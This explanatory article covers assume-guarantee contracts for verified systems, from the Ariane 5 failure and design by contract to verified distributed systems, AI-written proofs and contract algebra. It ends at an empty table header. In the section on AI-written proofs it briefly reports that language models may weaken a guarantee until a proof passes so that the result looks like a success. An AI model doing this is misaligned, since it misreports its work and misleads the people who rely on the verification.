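# Assume-guarantee contracts: stating, proving and monitoring what a verified component assumes about its environment

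## What a verified component assumes about its surroundings

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program, circuit or control system has a stated property, such as that a valve never opens above a certain pressure. The proof covers every case that the mathematical description allows, including cases no one thought to test. But the description can't include everything that affects the system. Engineers who verify a braking controller, for example, prove the property for the controller and make assumptions about the road, tyres, driver and weather. An assume-guarantee contract records these assumptions alongside the proven property and states that the controller has the property if its surroundings meet the assumptions. Other people can then try to prove the assumptions, test them, or check them while the system runs.

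### The Ariane 5 failure

The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, is the usual example of a condition that nobody wrote down where it mattered. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, the rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded. The European Space Agency and the French space agency CNES appointed the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, whose report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traces the loss to the conversion of a single number.

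The conversion took place in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement and sends the results to the main computer. Ariane 5 used practically the same unit and software as its predecessor, Ariane 4. One software routine aligned the measuring platform before launch. Its results were meaningless after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because this had allowed earlier Ariane rockets to restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. Launch crews used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the routine, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4.

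The routine computed the horizontal bias, a quantity related to the horizontal velocity that the platform senses. It then converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, whose maximum is 32,767. Ariane 4's trajectory kept the value below that limit with an adequate margin, but Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast. About 37 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, the value exceeded the limit and the conversion raised an error. The back-up unit shut down, as its specification required after any error of this kind, and the active unit, which ran identical software, did the same about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then put diagnostic data on the bus, which the main computer used as flight data, turning the nozzles to full deflection to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

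The engineers had analysed every operation that could raise such an error, including this conversion, and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, among them the horizontal bias, because the computer had to stay under a workload target of 80% and because further reasoning suggested that these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That reasoning was faulty for the horizontal bias. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data in it, and concluded that the designers had not fully understood what values the variable could take after lift-off. So the code was safe on Ariane 4 because of that rocket's flight path, but nobody had proved that it was safe. The project partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements. They knew of the assumption, but it was, in the Board's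 words, "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review".

The Board thought that declaring the unit's operating limits would have revealed the mismatch, and it wanted to make such declarations mandatory for every mission-critical device. It also told the project to identify all the implicit assumptions its flight software makes about the values that equipment supplies, and to check them against the restrictions on that equipment.

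### The basic terms

The *component* is the part of a system that someone is verifying, in this case the inertial reference unit. Its *environment* is everything outside it that can affect it or be affected by it, which here includes the rocket's motion, the main computer, and the ground crew who may hold the countdown. The *interface* consists of the variables or events through which the component and environment affect each other. For this unit, they are the accelerations and rotations it takes in and the attitude and velocity data it sends out. A *trace* is a record of the interface variables over time.

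A *guarantee* is a property that engineers claim for the component, such as correct attitude data in every cycle of the flight. An *assumption* is a condition on the environment that this claim depends on. It must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be false. "Horizontal velocity stays below a given figure for the first 40 seconds of flight" is falsifiable, whereas "the environment behaves reasonably" is too vague for any observation to disprove.

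That last assumption takes more work to write than it seems. The limit in the code applied to the horizontal bias, a value internal to the unit that trajectory planners don't use. Someone therefore has to work out which velocities at the interface keep the bias in range.

The design relied on three other assumptions. The alignment routine assumed that the rocket was standing still in a known position. The main computer's software assumed that the bus carried flight data wherever it expected flight data. And the rule that a unit should shut down after any error made sense only if errors came from random hardware faults, which an identical second unit would probably escape. The Board attributed this last assumption to a culture within the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures. A contract that stated only the velocity limit would have prevented this accident but left the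 other three assumptions unstated.

### The accident as a missing contract

The best-known reading of the accident appeared half a year after the Board's report, when Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called it a "reuse specification error", meaning that the project had reused software that carried no precise statement of what it needed. Meyer had designed the programming language Eiffel, in which a programmer can put such a statement at the head of a routine as a precondition, a condition that must hold whenever another part of the program calls the routine. A one-line precondition requiring that the horizontal bias not exceed a stated maximum would have been enough here. Jézéquel and Meyer argued that any competent quality-assurance team would have checked every call against that line and seen that the Ariane 5 software could violate it. Their answer to whether this would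 have saved the rocket was "Probably yes". They also held that the original analysis had been right for Ariane 4, which the Board had not conceded.

Ken Garlington wrote a long critique of the article, which Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld (1998) reconstructed and broadly endorsed. The programmers had worked to Ariane 4's requirements, and the limit on the variable was missing from the requirements for Ariane 5. The mistake was therefore in the requirements, and a better requirements process with integrated testing is a more natural remedy than a different programming language. Jézéquel replied that the article had been much less ambitious than Garlington supposed. Ladkin's own position was closer to Jézéquel and Meyer's than his criticism of their reasoning suggests. He considered it good practice to document range assumptions explicitly and thought that anyone reviewing a system's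 safety should examine that documentation, though he conceded that inspectors might skim over it.

The requirements reading fits the Board's findings better. To use a precondition, a reviewer would have had to compare it with the Ariane 5 trajectory, which the partners had agreed to leave out of the specification. A written limit would at least have given the reviewer a reason to ask for the trajectory data. The Board also found that a ground test feeding the unit simulated signals from the predicted flight would have exposed the failure. A contract would therefore not have been the only way to catch the false assumption, though it would probably have taken little effort.

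### From preconditions to contracts

The precondition is older than Eiffel. In 1969 Tony Hoare introduced the notation P {Q} R, which means that if P is true before the program Q starts, R will be true when it finishes. Meyer (1992) built a method of software design called design by contract on the same idea, and explained it with a courier firm. The client hands over a package of at most 5 kilograms, no more than 2 metres in any dimension, and pays 100 francs; the firm delivers it within four hours. Under what Meyer called the "No Hidden Clauses" rule, a client who meets the listed conditions is entitled to the service, and the supplier may not add others later. The Ariane unit did have an unlisted condition. A precondition, however, concerns only the moment of the call. Programs that run side by side can disturb each other at any time, and in the early 1980s Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy,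 and separately Cliff Jones, worked out proof methods in which the assumption covers what the other programs do throughout the run. Later researchers applied contracts to physical systems such as vehicles, where an assumption may concern the noise in a sensor, the grip of a tyre or the behaviour of other drivers.

### From the model to the deployed system

Hoare could treat the computer as a formal object that does what its manual describes. With a vehicle or a lift that no longer works, because the proof concerns a model and the customer rides in the real thing. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of the assumptions that researchers make about computer-controlled physical systems, set out the relation between the two. Let m be the model and x the material that engineers used in building or checking it, such as training data or calibration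 logs. Let w be the real system and e the conditions it meets in operation. An abstract guarantee Ĝ is a property of m and x, and engineers can establish it at a desk. An operational guarantee G is a property of w in e. An assumption A is a condition on all four together. With ⊨ for "satisfies", the link is:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (w, e, m, x ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

If the model has the property, and the assumptions are true of this model and this deployment, then the deployed system has the property too. The proof shows only that the model has the property. Someone must show by other means that the assumptions hold, and until then the guarantee covers only the model.

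*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) describes a lift in which the sensor at each floor is on while the car is anywhere from 8.25 inches below the floor to 0.25 inch above it. A rising car travels a further 8 inches after the motor switches off. The control software switches the motor off as soon as the sensor comes on, so the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough for passengers to step out. If the brake wears and the car travels 12 inches instead of 8, it stops 3.75 inches too high. The software still meets its specification, and any proof about it is still valid, but an assumption about the brake has failed. Jackson and Zave had worked out the distinction behind this example in the 1990s. A requirement is a condition that the customer wants to see in the world, and a specification is a condition at the interface that a programmer can build to. The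 requirement follows from the specification only given true statements about the environment.

Li and colleagues define an assumption as a necessary condition for the guarantee, but in the formula it is a sufficient one. A system whose assumptions are false may still be safe by luck, but the formula no longer gives a reason to believe that it is. The assumptions A also cover more than the environment in the ordinary sense, since they include the model's faithfulness to the component. One of Li and colleagues' examples is the assumption that the data a system receives in operation follow the same distribution as the data used to train and calibrate its model. This assumption concerns both the world and a dataset, and statistical tests can show it to be false.

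They also observe that assume-guarantee frameworks, where researchers most often write assumptions formally, treat them as statements to prove and not as "interfaces to the inherently informal world". This complaint is fair. Proof is the right tool when one component's assumption is another component's guarantee, and proving an assumption this way is called discharging it. But each proof has its own assumptions, and the chain eventually reaches something like a brake lining or a passenger, whose behavior no theorem covers.

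### Guaranteed safe AI

Some AI researchers want proofs of this kind for AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper whose seventeen signatories include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, defines "guaranteed safe AI" as a family of approaches that give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. These approaches combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it, and the safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier supplies a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, to show that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

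In the terms of the formula above, "relative to the world model" means that the verifier delivers Ĝ. To try to close the remaining gap, the definition requires the model to cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that bear on the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of including too much. How anyone could meet that requirement for an open-ended system is disputed. Dalrymple and colleagues reply to sceptics that every approach to AI safety rests on some beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit.

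That is true of whatever the model contains, but less obviously true of what lies outside its boundary. The specification of the Ariane unit was explicit about many things, but a reader could have studied all of it without learning that the trajectory was missing. Dalrymple and colleagues already suggest splitting a large proof into smaller ones, with interface contracts between the components. It is harder to say whether contracts can also express the model's boundary as a set of assumptions that someone could test and find false.

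What a verified component assumes about its surroundings may well differ between applications. For an AI system that translates code between programming languages, the world model that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch consists of constraints on the program's inputs and a statement of what an attacker can and cannot do. The input constraints are preconditions in Hoare's sense, and the statement about attackers is already an assumption. For a self-driving car, the world model is a set of driving scenarios, and they propose monitors that check during driving whether its assumptions still hold, with a back-up system that takes over if they do not. For a medical diagnosis agent, it is a model of the human body and of the outside factors that contribute to disease, and it is hard to say even what the interface between the agent and its surroundings would be.

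## Listing the assumptions a proof rests on

Before engineers can write a contract for a component, they need a list of what its proof depends on. They can find every assumption made inside the model by reading the theorem and its axioms and definitions, because a proof checker rejects any proof that uses a hypothesis missing from the theorem. The theorem does not include assumptions about how the model relates to the running system, so engineers have to find those by going through the system and asking what could differ from the model.

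### Taking the inventory

A list of assumptions can start with inputs and the initial state, since they appear in most theorems. An input assumption limits the size, format or range of what arrives at the interface, as a stated limit on horizontal velocity would have done for the Ariane unit. An initial-state assumption restricts the states in which the system can start. For example, a proof that a drone stays inside a corridor may require it to start near the middle at low speed. Such a proof doesn't cover a drone that a gust has already pushed to the edge.

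Proofs about systems that act in the physical world also rest on assumptions about sensing and timing. The list has to include how noisy measurements may be, how many can go missing, and how old a reading may be when the controller uses it. These assumptions are easy to overlook because, in the simplest models, the controller receives the true state of the world at regular intervals.

A program depends on the compiler, the operating system and the hardware. Engineers who verify source code assume that the compiler translates it correctly, and often that a second tool has correctly translated it into the language of the proof. If they verify the compiled program instead, they no longer need to assume that the compiler is correct. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof of this kind for a Linux process running on x86, the processor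 family in most PCs and servers. Such a proof needs a correct mathematical description of the x86 instructions, which Leip concedes is harder to write than one for a simpler design such as RISC-V. The same description can then be used for programs written in any language and compiled with any compiler.

The proof tools belong on the list too. A proof assistant such as Lean uses a small program, the kernel, to check every step, and a faulty kernel could accept an invalid proof. Lean (2026), the project that develops the tool, lists several kernels that different people wrote in C++, Rust and Lean itself. If two of them disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug. Agreement between kernels is good evidence that the proof is valid, but it is no evidence that the theorem is the right one.

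The remaining assumptions are about other agents and people. Other agents may be programs that write to the same file or drivers who share the road. The people include those who operate, maintain and update the system. Jackson's lift, for example, stopped level with the floor only as long as someone replaced worn brakes.

Each entry should be falsifiable. "The network never loses or duplicates a message between two servers" is falsifiable because anyone who knows that the servers communicate over UDP, an internet protocol that allows both loss and duplication, can see that it is false. It also helps to record who is responsible for keeping the assumption true and what happens to the guarantee if they fail.

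### What researchers write down

Few published proofs list their assumptions. To find out which assumptions researchers state, Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems from 2014 to 2024. Of these, 43 were about verification, 36 about control, and 25 about runtime assurance, which means checking and correcting a system while it operates. The team extracted each formal claim about a system's behaviour and the conditions that supported it, looking for phrases such as "given" and "provided that" as well as the word "assume". They discarded unfalsifiable conditions and ended up with 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees.

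They then labelled each assumption by subject, using 14 labels that they had developed on a first batch of papers, and sorted the labels into four categories. An assumption could have more than one label. For example, a deadline for a camera's object detector concerns both timing and perception. The percentages below are therefore shares of 637 labels.

| Category | What it covers | Share of labels |
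|---|---|---|
| Modelling | The form of the mathematical description, its accuracy, and the properties of neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints | The environment and other agents, people, faults and attacks, and fixed tools such as simulators | 19.0% |
| Physical | Physical dynamics, limits of motors and brakes, initial state, timing | 18.7% |
| Interface and estimation | Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

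Assumptions about the form of the model account for 35.5% of the labels, and assumptions about its accuracy for another 14.3%. Assumptions about sensing and perception are rare, even where a guarantee plainly depends on them. Safety was the most common type of guarantee, yet perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the conditions behind safety than of those behind feasibility or performance. Li and colleagues suspect that many analyses take accurate sensing for granted. One exception is a paper by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay, which proves safety on the condition that at most a fixed number of measurements go missing in any window of a given length, which an engineer can check by counting the missing measurements.

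Papers also rarely stated their assumptions about neural networks, although learned components are common in these systems. Most treated a network as a mathematical function with convenient properties. If the guarantee then fails in practice, it is hard to tell whether the network caused the failure, because nobody wrote down what it was supposed to do.

Some of this pattern comes from the survey's design. Li and colleagues left out research on human interaction, real-time scheduling and security, so they were bound to find few assumptions about people or timing. They warn that they may have labelled some sensing assumptions as assumptions about the form of the model, and that researchers may have left out conditions to fit a page limit. But these limitations don't easily explain why perception assumptions are rarer for safety claims than for other guarantees, since the same people applied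 the same labels to both.

Li and colleagues recommend four changes to the way researchers report guarantees:

- **Initial state.** Say whether the guarantee depends on where the system starts. If it does, describe the set of permitted starting states and show how the result changes with the size of that set.
- **Sensing and perception.** State the limits on noise, delay and missing readings, and the lowest acceptable detection rate for objects that matter to safety. Show what happens when these limits become tighter or looser.
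- **Neural networks.** Report at least a few numbers, such as a Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the output can change when the input changes slightly.
- **Uncertainty.** Name the sources of randomness and keep chance in the data separate from chance in operation.

For the last of these they propose a standard form:

Pr_D [ Pr_Ω [guarantee] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

D stands for the collection of the data and Ω for the runs of the finished system. With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula means that if engineers repeated the data collection many times, at least 95% of the resulting systems would keep their guarantee in at least 99% of runs. Many papers give only a fixed worst-case bound, so readers can't tell how likely the system is to exceed it.

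### Where verified systems failed

Finding out which assumptions turn out to be false requires examining working code, not just surveying papers. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) did this in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* for three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each prototype keeps copies of data consistent across several servers and came with a machine-checked proof. The researchers read the code and specifications, tested the programs with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

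Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. None were in the distributed protocols, the rules by which the servers reach agreement, even though the researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs there. Mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs, so verification seems to have worked for the parts it covered.

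Most of the shim bugs came from a false assumption about the network, the disk or the operating system. Verdi's developers assumed a single call to the operating system would return a client's whole request. The network can deliver a request in pieces, and when it did, the server crashed. Chapar's algorithm was designed for a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, so a duplicate packet could overwrite a newer value with an older one. If a Verdi server recovering from a crash couldn't open its saved snapshot, perhaps because too many files were open, it behaved as if no snapshot existed and silently lost the data in it.

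In one case, a Verdi server crashed when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, because a function that came from verified code ran out of stack memory while assembling the missing entries. The proof was still valid, but it didn't cover memory use, so the developers were relying on an unstated assumption that there would be enough memory.

The more instructive of the two specification bugs concerns duplicate requests. A client that gets no answer may resend its request, and the server should carry it out only once. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues showed this by disabling the feature with a seven-line change, after which the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include the property, and they added a comment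 saying so to the source code. Anyone who builds an application on IronFleet needs to know about the omission, whether or not it counts as a bug. The other specification bug was a check in a Chapar client that could never fail, a problem that contracts can also have.

One of the three bugs in the tools prevented verification. The other two were worse because they allowed incorrect programs to pass. One of these occurred when incompatible libraries were installed, and the other when the operating system sent the verification tool a signal.

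Sixteen bugs in three prototypes are a small sample, and Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed problems in the operating system or hardware. Still, the result is encouraging for anyone listing a proof's assumptions, because the interface code, specifications and auxiliary tools where the bugs occurred usually come to only a few hundred lines. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no shim bugs.

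The researchers also built a toolkit that tests these assumptions and relies on the proof for the verified code. It reorders and duplicates packets, interrupts disk writes and makes operating system calls fail, all of which can legitimately happen in real systems. To test specifications, it disables pieces of the program and checks whether verification still passes, as it did after the seven-line change to IronFleet. The toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

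Developers who verify only a design and then write the program by hand have more assumptions to list. In *finding bugs in raft implementations*, Antithesis credits the formal specification of Raft, the protocol that Verdi also uses, with preventing a great many bugs, but argues that the finished code is "only as solid as the implementors' assumptions". Verdi avoided part of this problem by generating its program automatically from the verified code.

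### Proofs that AI writes

Until recently, the effort of producing proofs limited what anyone could verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company and Theorem, a formal-methods firm, used the language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, all from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software on huge numbers of generated inputs. Smith (2026) gives the length of the proofs in the title *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts it at a billion lines. No one could read either amount, so confidence in the result has to come from the proof checker and from the statement that Claude proved.

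That statement concerns 239 entry points, which are small test programs that pass a block of data to one of the libraries. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, the proofs address whether the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. A fuzz test can only try some inputs, while the proof covers all of them, under six conditions:

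- The input is smaller than 64 MB.
- The processor is a RISC-V processor and behaves as the mathematical model describes.
- The operating system behaves like the model of Linux used in the proof.
- The program runs in a single thread, so no other part of it changes the memory at the same time.
- The binary is static, meaning that it already contains all the library code it needs.
- The amount of memory is fixed.

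All six conditions are specific and falsifiable, but they exclude most of the places where people use these libraries. Most phones and PCs have Arm or x86 processors, and a library compiled for one of those is a different binary, to which the proof doesn't apply. Extending the result to that binary means assuming that its differences from the verified one cause no crashes, which puts the compiler back on the list of assumptions. The bugs that Claude found along the way, some of which had gone undetected for years, may well be more immediately useful, because a fault in the source code usually affects every version.

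Google DeepMind published a more ambitious proof in November 2026. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes AI agents that verified security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal. A human guides one agent in writing the specification. Other agents then search for proofs on their own, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel has checked it against the approved specification. The agents proved, among other things, that someone who steals a user's current keys can't read earlier messages, and that a conversation becomes secure again after such a theft.

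The proofs, about 6.5 million lines long, rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. That is 0.4% of the length of the proofs, but still a lot to read. For comparison, IronFleet's entire code base was 34,000 lines.

The trusted lines consist of specifications and a formal description of AArch64, the instruction set of modern Arm processors. Relying on the description means assuming that a real chip carries out each instruction as written. The specifications contain assumptions about what counts as secure and what an attacker can do. Chaudhuri and colleagues use both standard approaches to modeling these. Symbolic proofs treat encryption as perfect, so an attacker without the key learns nothing from a message. Computational proofs allow the attacker any calculation that is feasible in practice, and assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve that way. If someone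 finds a fast method for one of those problems, the proof remains valid but no longer guarantees that messages are secure.

The proofs also don't cover the Signal app. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that they cover a harness, a small program that calls the library to set up one-to-one sessions and exchange messages, and not the whole of libsignal. The app has its own code for calling the library, so a user who relies on the result has to assume that this code uses the library as the harness does. In the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, most of the bugs were in the code around the verified core.

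AI has made proofs much easier to produce, but it hasn't done the same for listing the assumptions they rest on. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services, but their example is fair. Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, had an AI model formalise one of the company's software packages and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but they argue that a run like this can't establish that the code is correct, because the AI wrote both the proof and the description of the code, and the proof is only about the description.

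Language models can go wrong at both steps this leaves to them. Researchers reported in May 2026 that models leave assumptions about inputs out of the specifications they write. If the code needs the missing assumption, the claim is false for some inputs and an honest proof attempt will fail, which at least alerts someone. It is more worrying if the model then weakens the guarantee until the proof passes, because the result looks like a success.

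The other step is describing the system. SysMoBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests how well language models write formal models of real concurrent and distributed systems, including a widely used implementation of Raft. It scores whether the formal model is well formed and runs, and separately whether it matches the behaviour of the code. Language models produced formal models that ran but did not match the code. Those results predate the current generation of AI, which probably does better. It is still worth comparing the formal model with the code, because a proof checker works only from the formal model and can't detect a mismatch. Li and colleagues would class the claim that the two match as an assumption about the accuracy of the model, and it needs its own evidence, such as a comparison of recorded runs.

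### A checklist for the Anthropic and Theorem proofs

The table below lists the assumptions that the 239 no-crash proofs rest on. Some are published conditions, and others follow from what the proofs cover.

| Item | What a user of the proof assumes | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Data arrive through one of the 239 entry points and are smaller than 64 MB | An application that accepts larger files or calls other functions |
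| Initial state | The program has just started, with a fixed amount of memory | An application that calls the library after hours of use, with memory nearly full |
| Sensing | Nothing, since the program reads data and measures nothing | Not applicable |
| Timing | A slow answer is acceptable, since no deadline is among the conditions | An input that keeps a server busy for an hour |
| Hardware | The processor follows the RISC-V model and memory keeps what the program stores | A chip with a design fault, or an Arm or x86 machine |
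| Operating system | Linux responds to each call as the model describes | A call that returns an error which the model rules out |
| Compiler | Nothing for the verified binary, but correct translation for any other | A crash in a version for another processor |
| Proof tools | The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | An independent checker that rejects one of them |
| Other agents | No other thread or program changes the memory during the run | An application that calls the library from two threads at once |
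| People | The user runs the verified version, and "no crash" is the property they need | An update without a new proof, or a wrong answer from a program that exits normally |

A user can check several of these assumptions in minutes, for example by looking up the processor or the size limit on uploads. The assumption in the first row takes more work to check. Test programs usually call a library's functions in a simple order, while an application may call them in many orders and keep data between calls. The application's developers could record the calls it makes in normal use and compare them with those in the entry point. If the two differ, the developers can extend the entry point and ask for a new proof, which now takes far less work than it used to. Until they have one, they would do well to restrict the application to the calls that the existing proof covers, or to have a monitor report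 any others.

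## Writing assumptions and guarantees as a contract

The checklist for the no-crash proofs uses plain English, which is enough for a user who has one program to check. An engineer who combines several verified components also has to work out what the combination assumes, which is easier if the assumptions are in a form suited to calculation. Carmakers and aerospace companies ran into this problem after they began buying whole subsystems from suppliers, because they discovered many errors only when they put the parts together. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007) defines a contract as a pair of sets, so that comparing and combining contracts become operations on sets. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) gives the theory a book-length treatment. *The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022) describes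 these contracts as the technical counterpart of the legal agreements between companies in a supply chain.

### A car that follows another

Take a car that follows another in a single lane. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, derived the smallest gap at which the follower can always avoid hitting the car in front. The three researchers, who worked at the company Mobileye, wanted a rule they could prove because test drives are a poor way to show that a car is very safe. Showing that it causes no more than one fatal accident in a billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, and a change to the software would mean starting again. Their formula for the gap is:

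d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + a_acc·ρ)² / (2·a_min) − v_f² / (2·a_max)

If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero. Here v_r is the follower's speed, v_f the lead car's speed, and ρ the follower's reaction time. The follower accelerates by at most a_acc while it reacts and then brakes by at least a_min. The lead car brakes by at most a_max.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The follower takes 1 second to react, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² in that second, and then brakes at no less than 4 m/s². The lead car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the follower covers 21 m while reacting and reaches 22 m/s, then needs another 60.5 m to stop. The lead car stops in 25 m. The safe gap is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m.

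We only need to compare where the two cars stop. At some moment they have the same speed, and from then on the lead car is slower because it brakes harder, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. If the gap falls below the safe distance, the follower has 1 second to react and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that obeys this rule never hits the car in front.

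The proof fails if the lead car can brake at 10 m/s². That car then stops in 20 m, and the safe gap grows to 61.5 m. A follower that kept a gap of 56.5 m would be 5 m too close and could hit the stationary car at about 6.3 m/s (23 km/h), even though it had done everything its designers promised.

Designers can't avoid the problem by assuming the worst. If the lead car could stop dead, the follower would need an 81.5 m gap, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that treating every vehicle ahead as stationary does not allow normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the braking limit so that every driver, human or robotic, knows what to assume about the others.

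The result also assumes that the lead car does not roll backwards, that no third car cuts into the gap, and that the road has enough grip for the follower to brake at 4 m/s². *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which states the same rule as a theorem in a formal model, adds the assumption that a car has to stop completely and change gear before it can drive the other way.

### Contracts as sets of traces

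A contract is a pair (A, G) in which both A and G are sets of traces. A contains every trace on which the assumption is true, and G contains every trace on which the guarantee is true. In the car example, a trace records the movement of both cars, the grip of the road, the rainfall, and the gap that the follower's distance sensor reports. The follower's contract needs three sets:

- **L**, for lead car and road: the lead car never brakes harder than 8 m/s² or rolls backwards, no one cuts in, and the road has enough grip.
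- **S**, for sensor: the reported gap is always within 1 m of the true gap.
- **N**, for no collision: the follower never hits the lead car.

The contract is (L ∩ S, N), where L ∩ S is the set of traces that belong to both L and S. To allow for the sensor's error, the follower keeps a reported gap of at least 57.5 m at these speeds, which makes the true gap at least 56.5 m. The example ignores errors in measuring speed, which a real contract would also have to limit.

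An environment is also a set of traces, the ones that can occur at the interface in a given place and use. It is a valid environment for the contract if all its traces are in A. By this definition, Ariane 5 was not a valid environment for its inertial reference unit.

A component M is a valid implementation if M ∩ A ⊆ G, where ⊆ means "is contained in". This means that the guarantee holds on every trace of M that satisfies the assumption. On all other traces, M may do anything. A follower that crashes whenever the lead car brakes at 10 m/s² is a valid implementation of the contract above.

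Because of this freedom, two different guarantees can describe the same components. Under the assumption L ∩ S, "no collision" and "no collision, unless the assumption is false" accept exactly the same followers. To settle on one version, Benveniste and colleagues replace G with G ∪ ¬A, where ∪ means "or" and ¬ means "not". This gives the contract's saturated form, whose guarantee is the largest set of traces that a valid implementation can have. Every contract has an equivalent saturated form. The rules for refinement and composition below apply to saturated contracts.

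### Replacing one component with another

A contract (A′, G′) refines (A, G) if A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G. A component built to the first contract can then replace one built to the second, because it works in every environment that A allows and its behavior there satisfies G.

A weaker assumption is a larger set of traces, so the direction of containment is easy to get wrong. For example, a more cautious follower allows for lead cars braking at up to 10 m/s² and therefore keeps a reported gap of 62.5 m. Every trace on which the lead car never brakes harder than 8 m/s² is also one on which it never brakes harder than 10, so the new assumption contains the old one. The saturated guarantee shrinks, since "no collision unless the lead car brakes harder than 10" permits fewer traces than the same statement with 8. The cautious follower, whose gap is 5 m longer, can therefore replace the original, but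 the original can't replace it.

### Adding the distance sensor

The sensor comes from another supplier and has its own contract, which states that if rain always stays below 10 mm/h, the reported gap is always within 1 m of the true gap. The contract is the pair (R, S), where R is the set of traces that satisfy the assumption about rain and S is the set of traces that satisfy the guarantee about the reported gap.

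To compose two saturated contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂) means to find the contract of the system that contains both components:

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The first line means that both guarantees hold. Without the term ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂) in the second line, the environment would have to satisfy both assumptions in full, including the follower's assumption about the sensor, even though the sensor is now part of the system. The term adds all traces on which at least one component violates its guarantee. Correct components never produce such traces, so the environment does not have to prevent them.

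On any trace in L ∩ R, the lead car and road behave as assumed and the rain stays light. If the sensor is accurate on this trace, both components' assumptions hold and the trace is in A₁ ∩ A₂. If the sensor is inaccurate, it violates its guarantee, which applies because the rain is light, and the trace is in ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂). The trace is in A either way, so L ∩ R is enough and sensor accuracy no longer has to be assumed. The assumptions about the lead car, the road and the rain remain, because neither component guarantees them.

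The exact set A is somewhat larger than L ∩ R, but engineers can publish the simpler contract (L ∩ R, N) because the composed contract refines it. *A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures* (2024) gives the general condition behind the formula. A valid environment for the whole system must be a valid environment for the follower when combined with a correct sensor, and a valid environment for the sensor when combined with a correct follower.

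An assumption can be dropped only if the other component's guarantee is strong enough to imply it. If the sensor were accurate only to 2 m, an error of 1.5 m would violate the follower's assumption without violating the sensor's guarantee, so the assumption would remain. The guarantees also need to be saturated before they are combined, because combining the plain guarantees N and S would give a system guarantee that includes accurate readings in a cloudburst, which the sensor's maker never claimed.

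Writing the remaining assumptions side by side also shows that two of them are connected, because rain affects the grip of the road as well as the sensor. The limit of 10 mm/h came from the sensor's maker, who had no reason to consider tyres, so someone still has to check that a road in 9 mm/h of rain has enough grip for the follower to brake at 4 m/s².

After an accident, the two contracts help show who was responsible. Graebener, Incer and Murray (2025), in *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a contract one of three values on a recorded trace. It is idle if the assumption is false, active if both the assumption and the guarantee are true, and it fails if the assumption is true and the guarantee is false. The table gives these values for five traces of the example.

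| What happened | Sensor's contract | Follower's contract |
|---|---|---|
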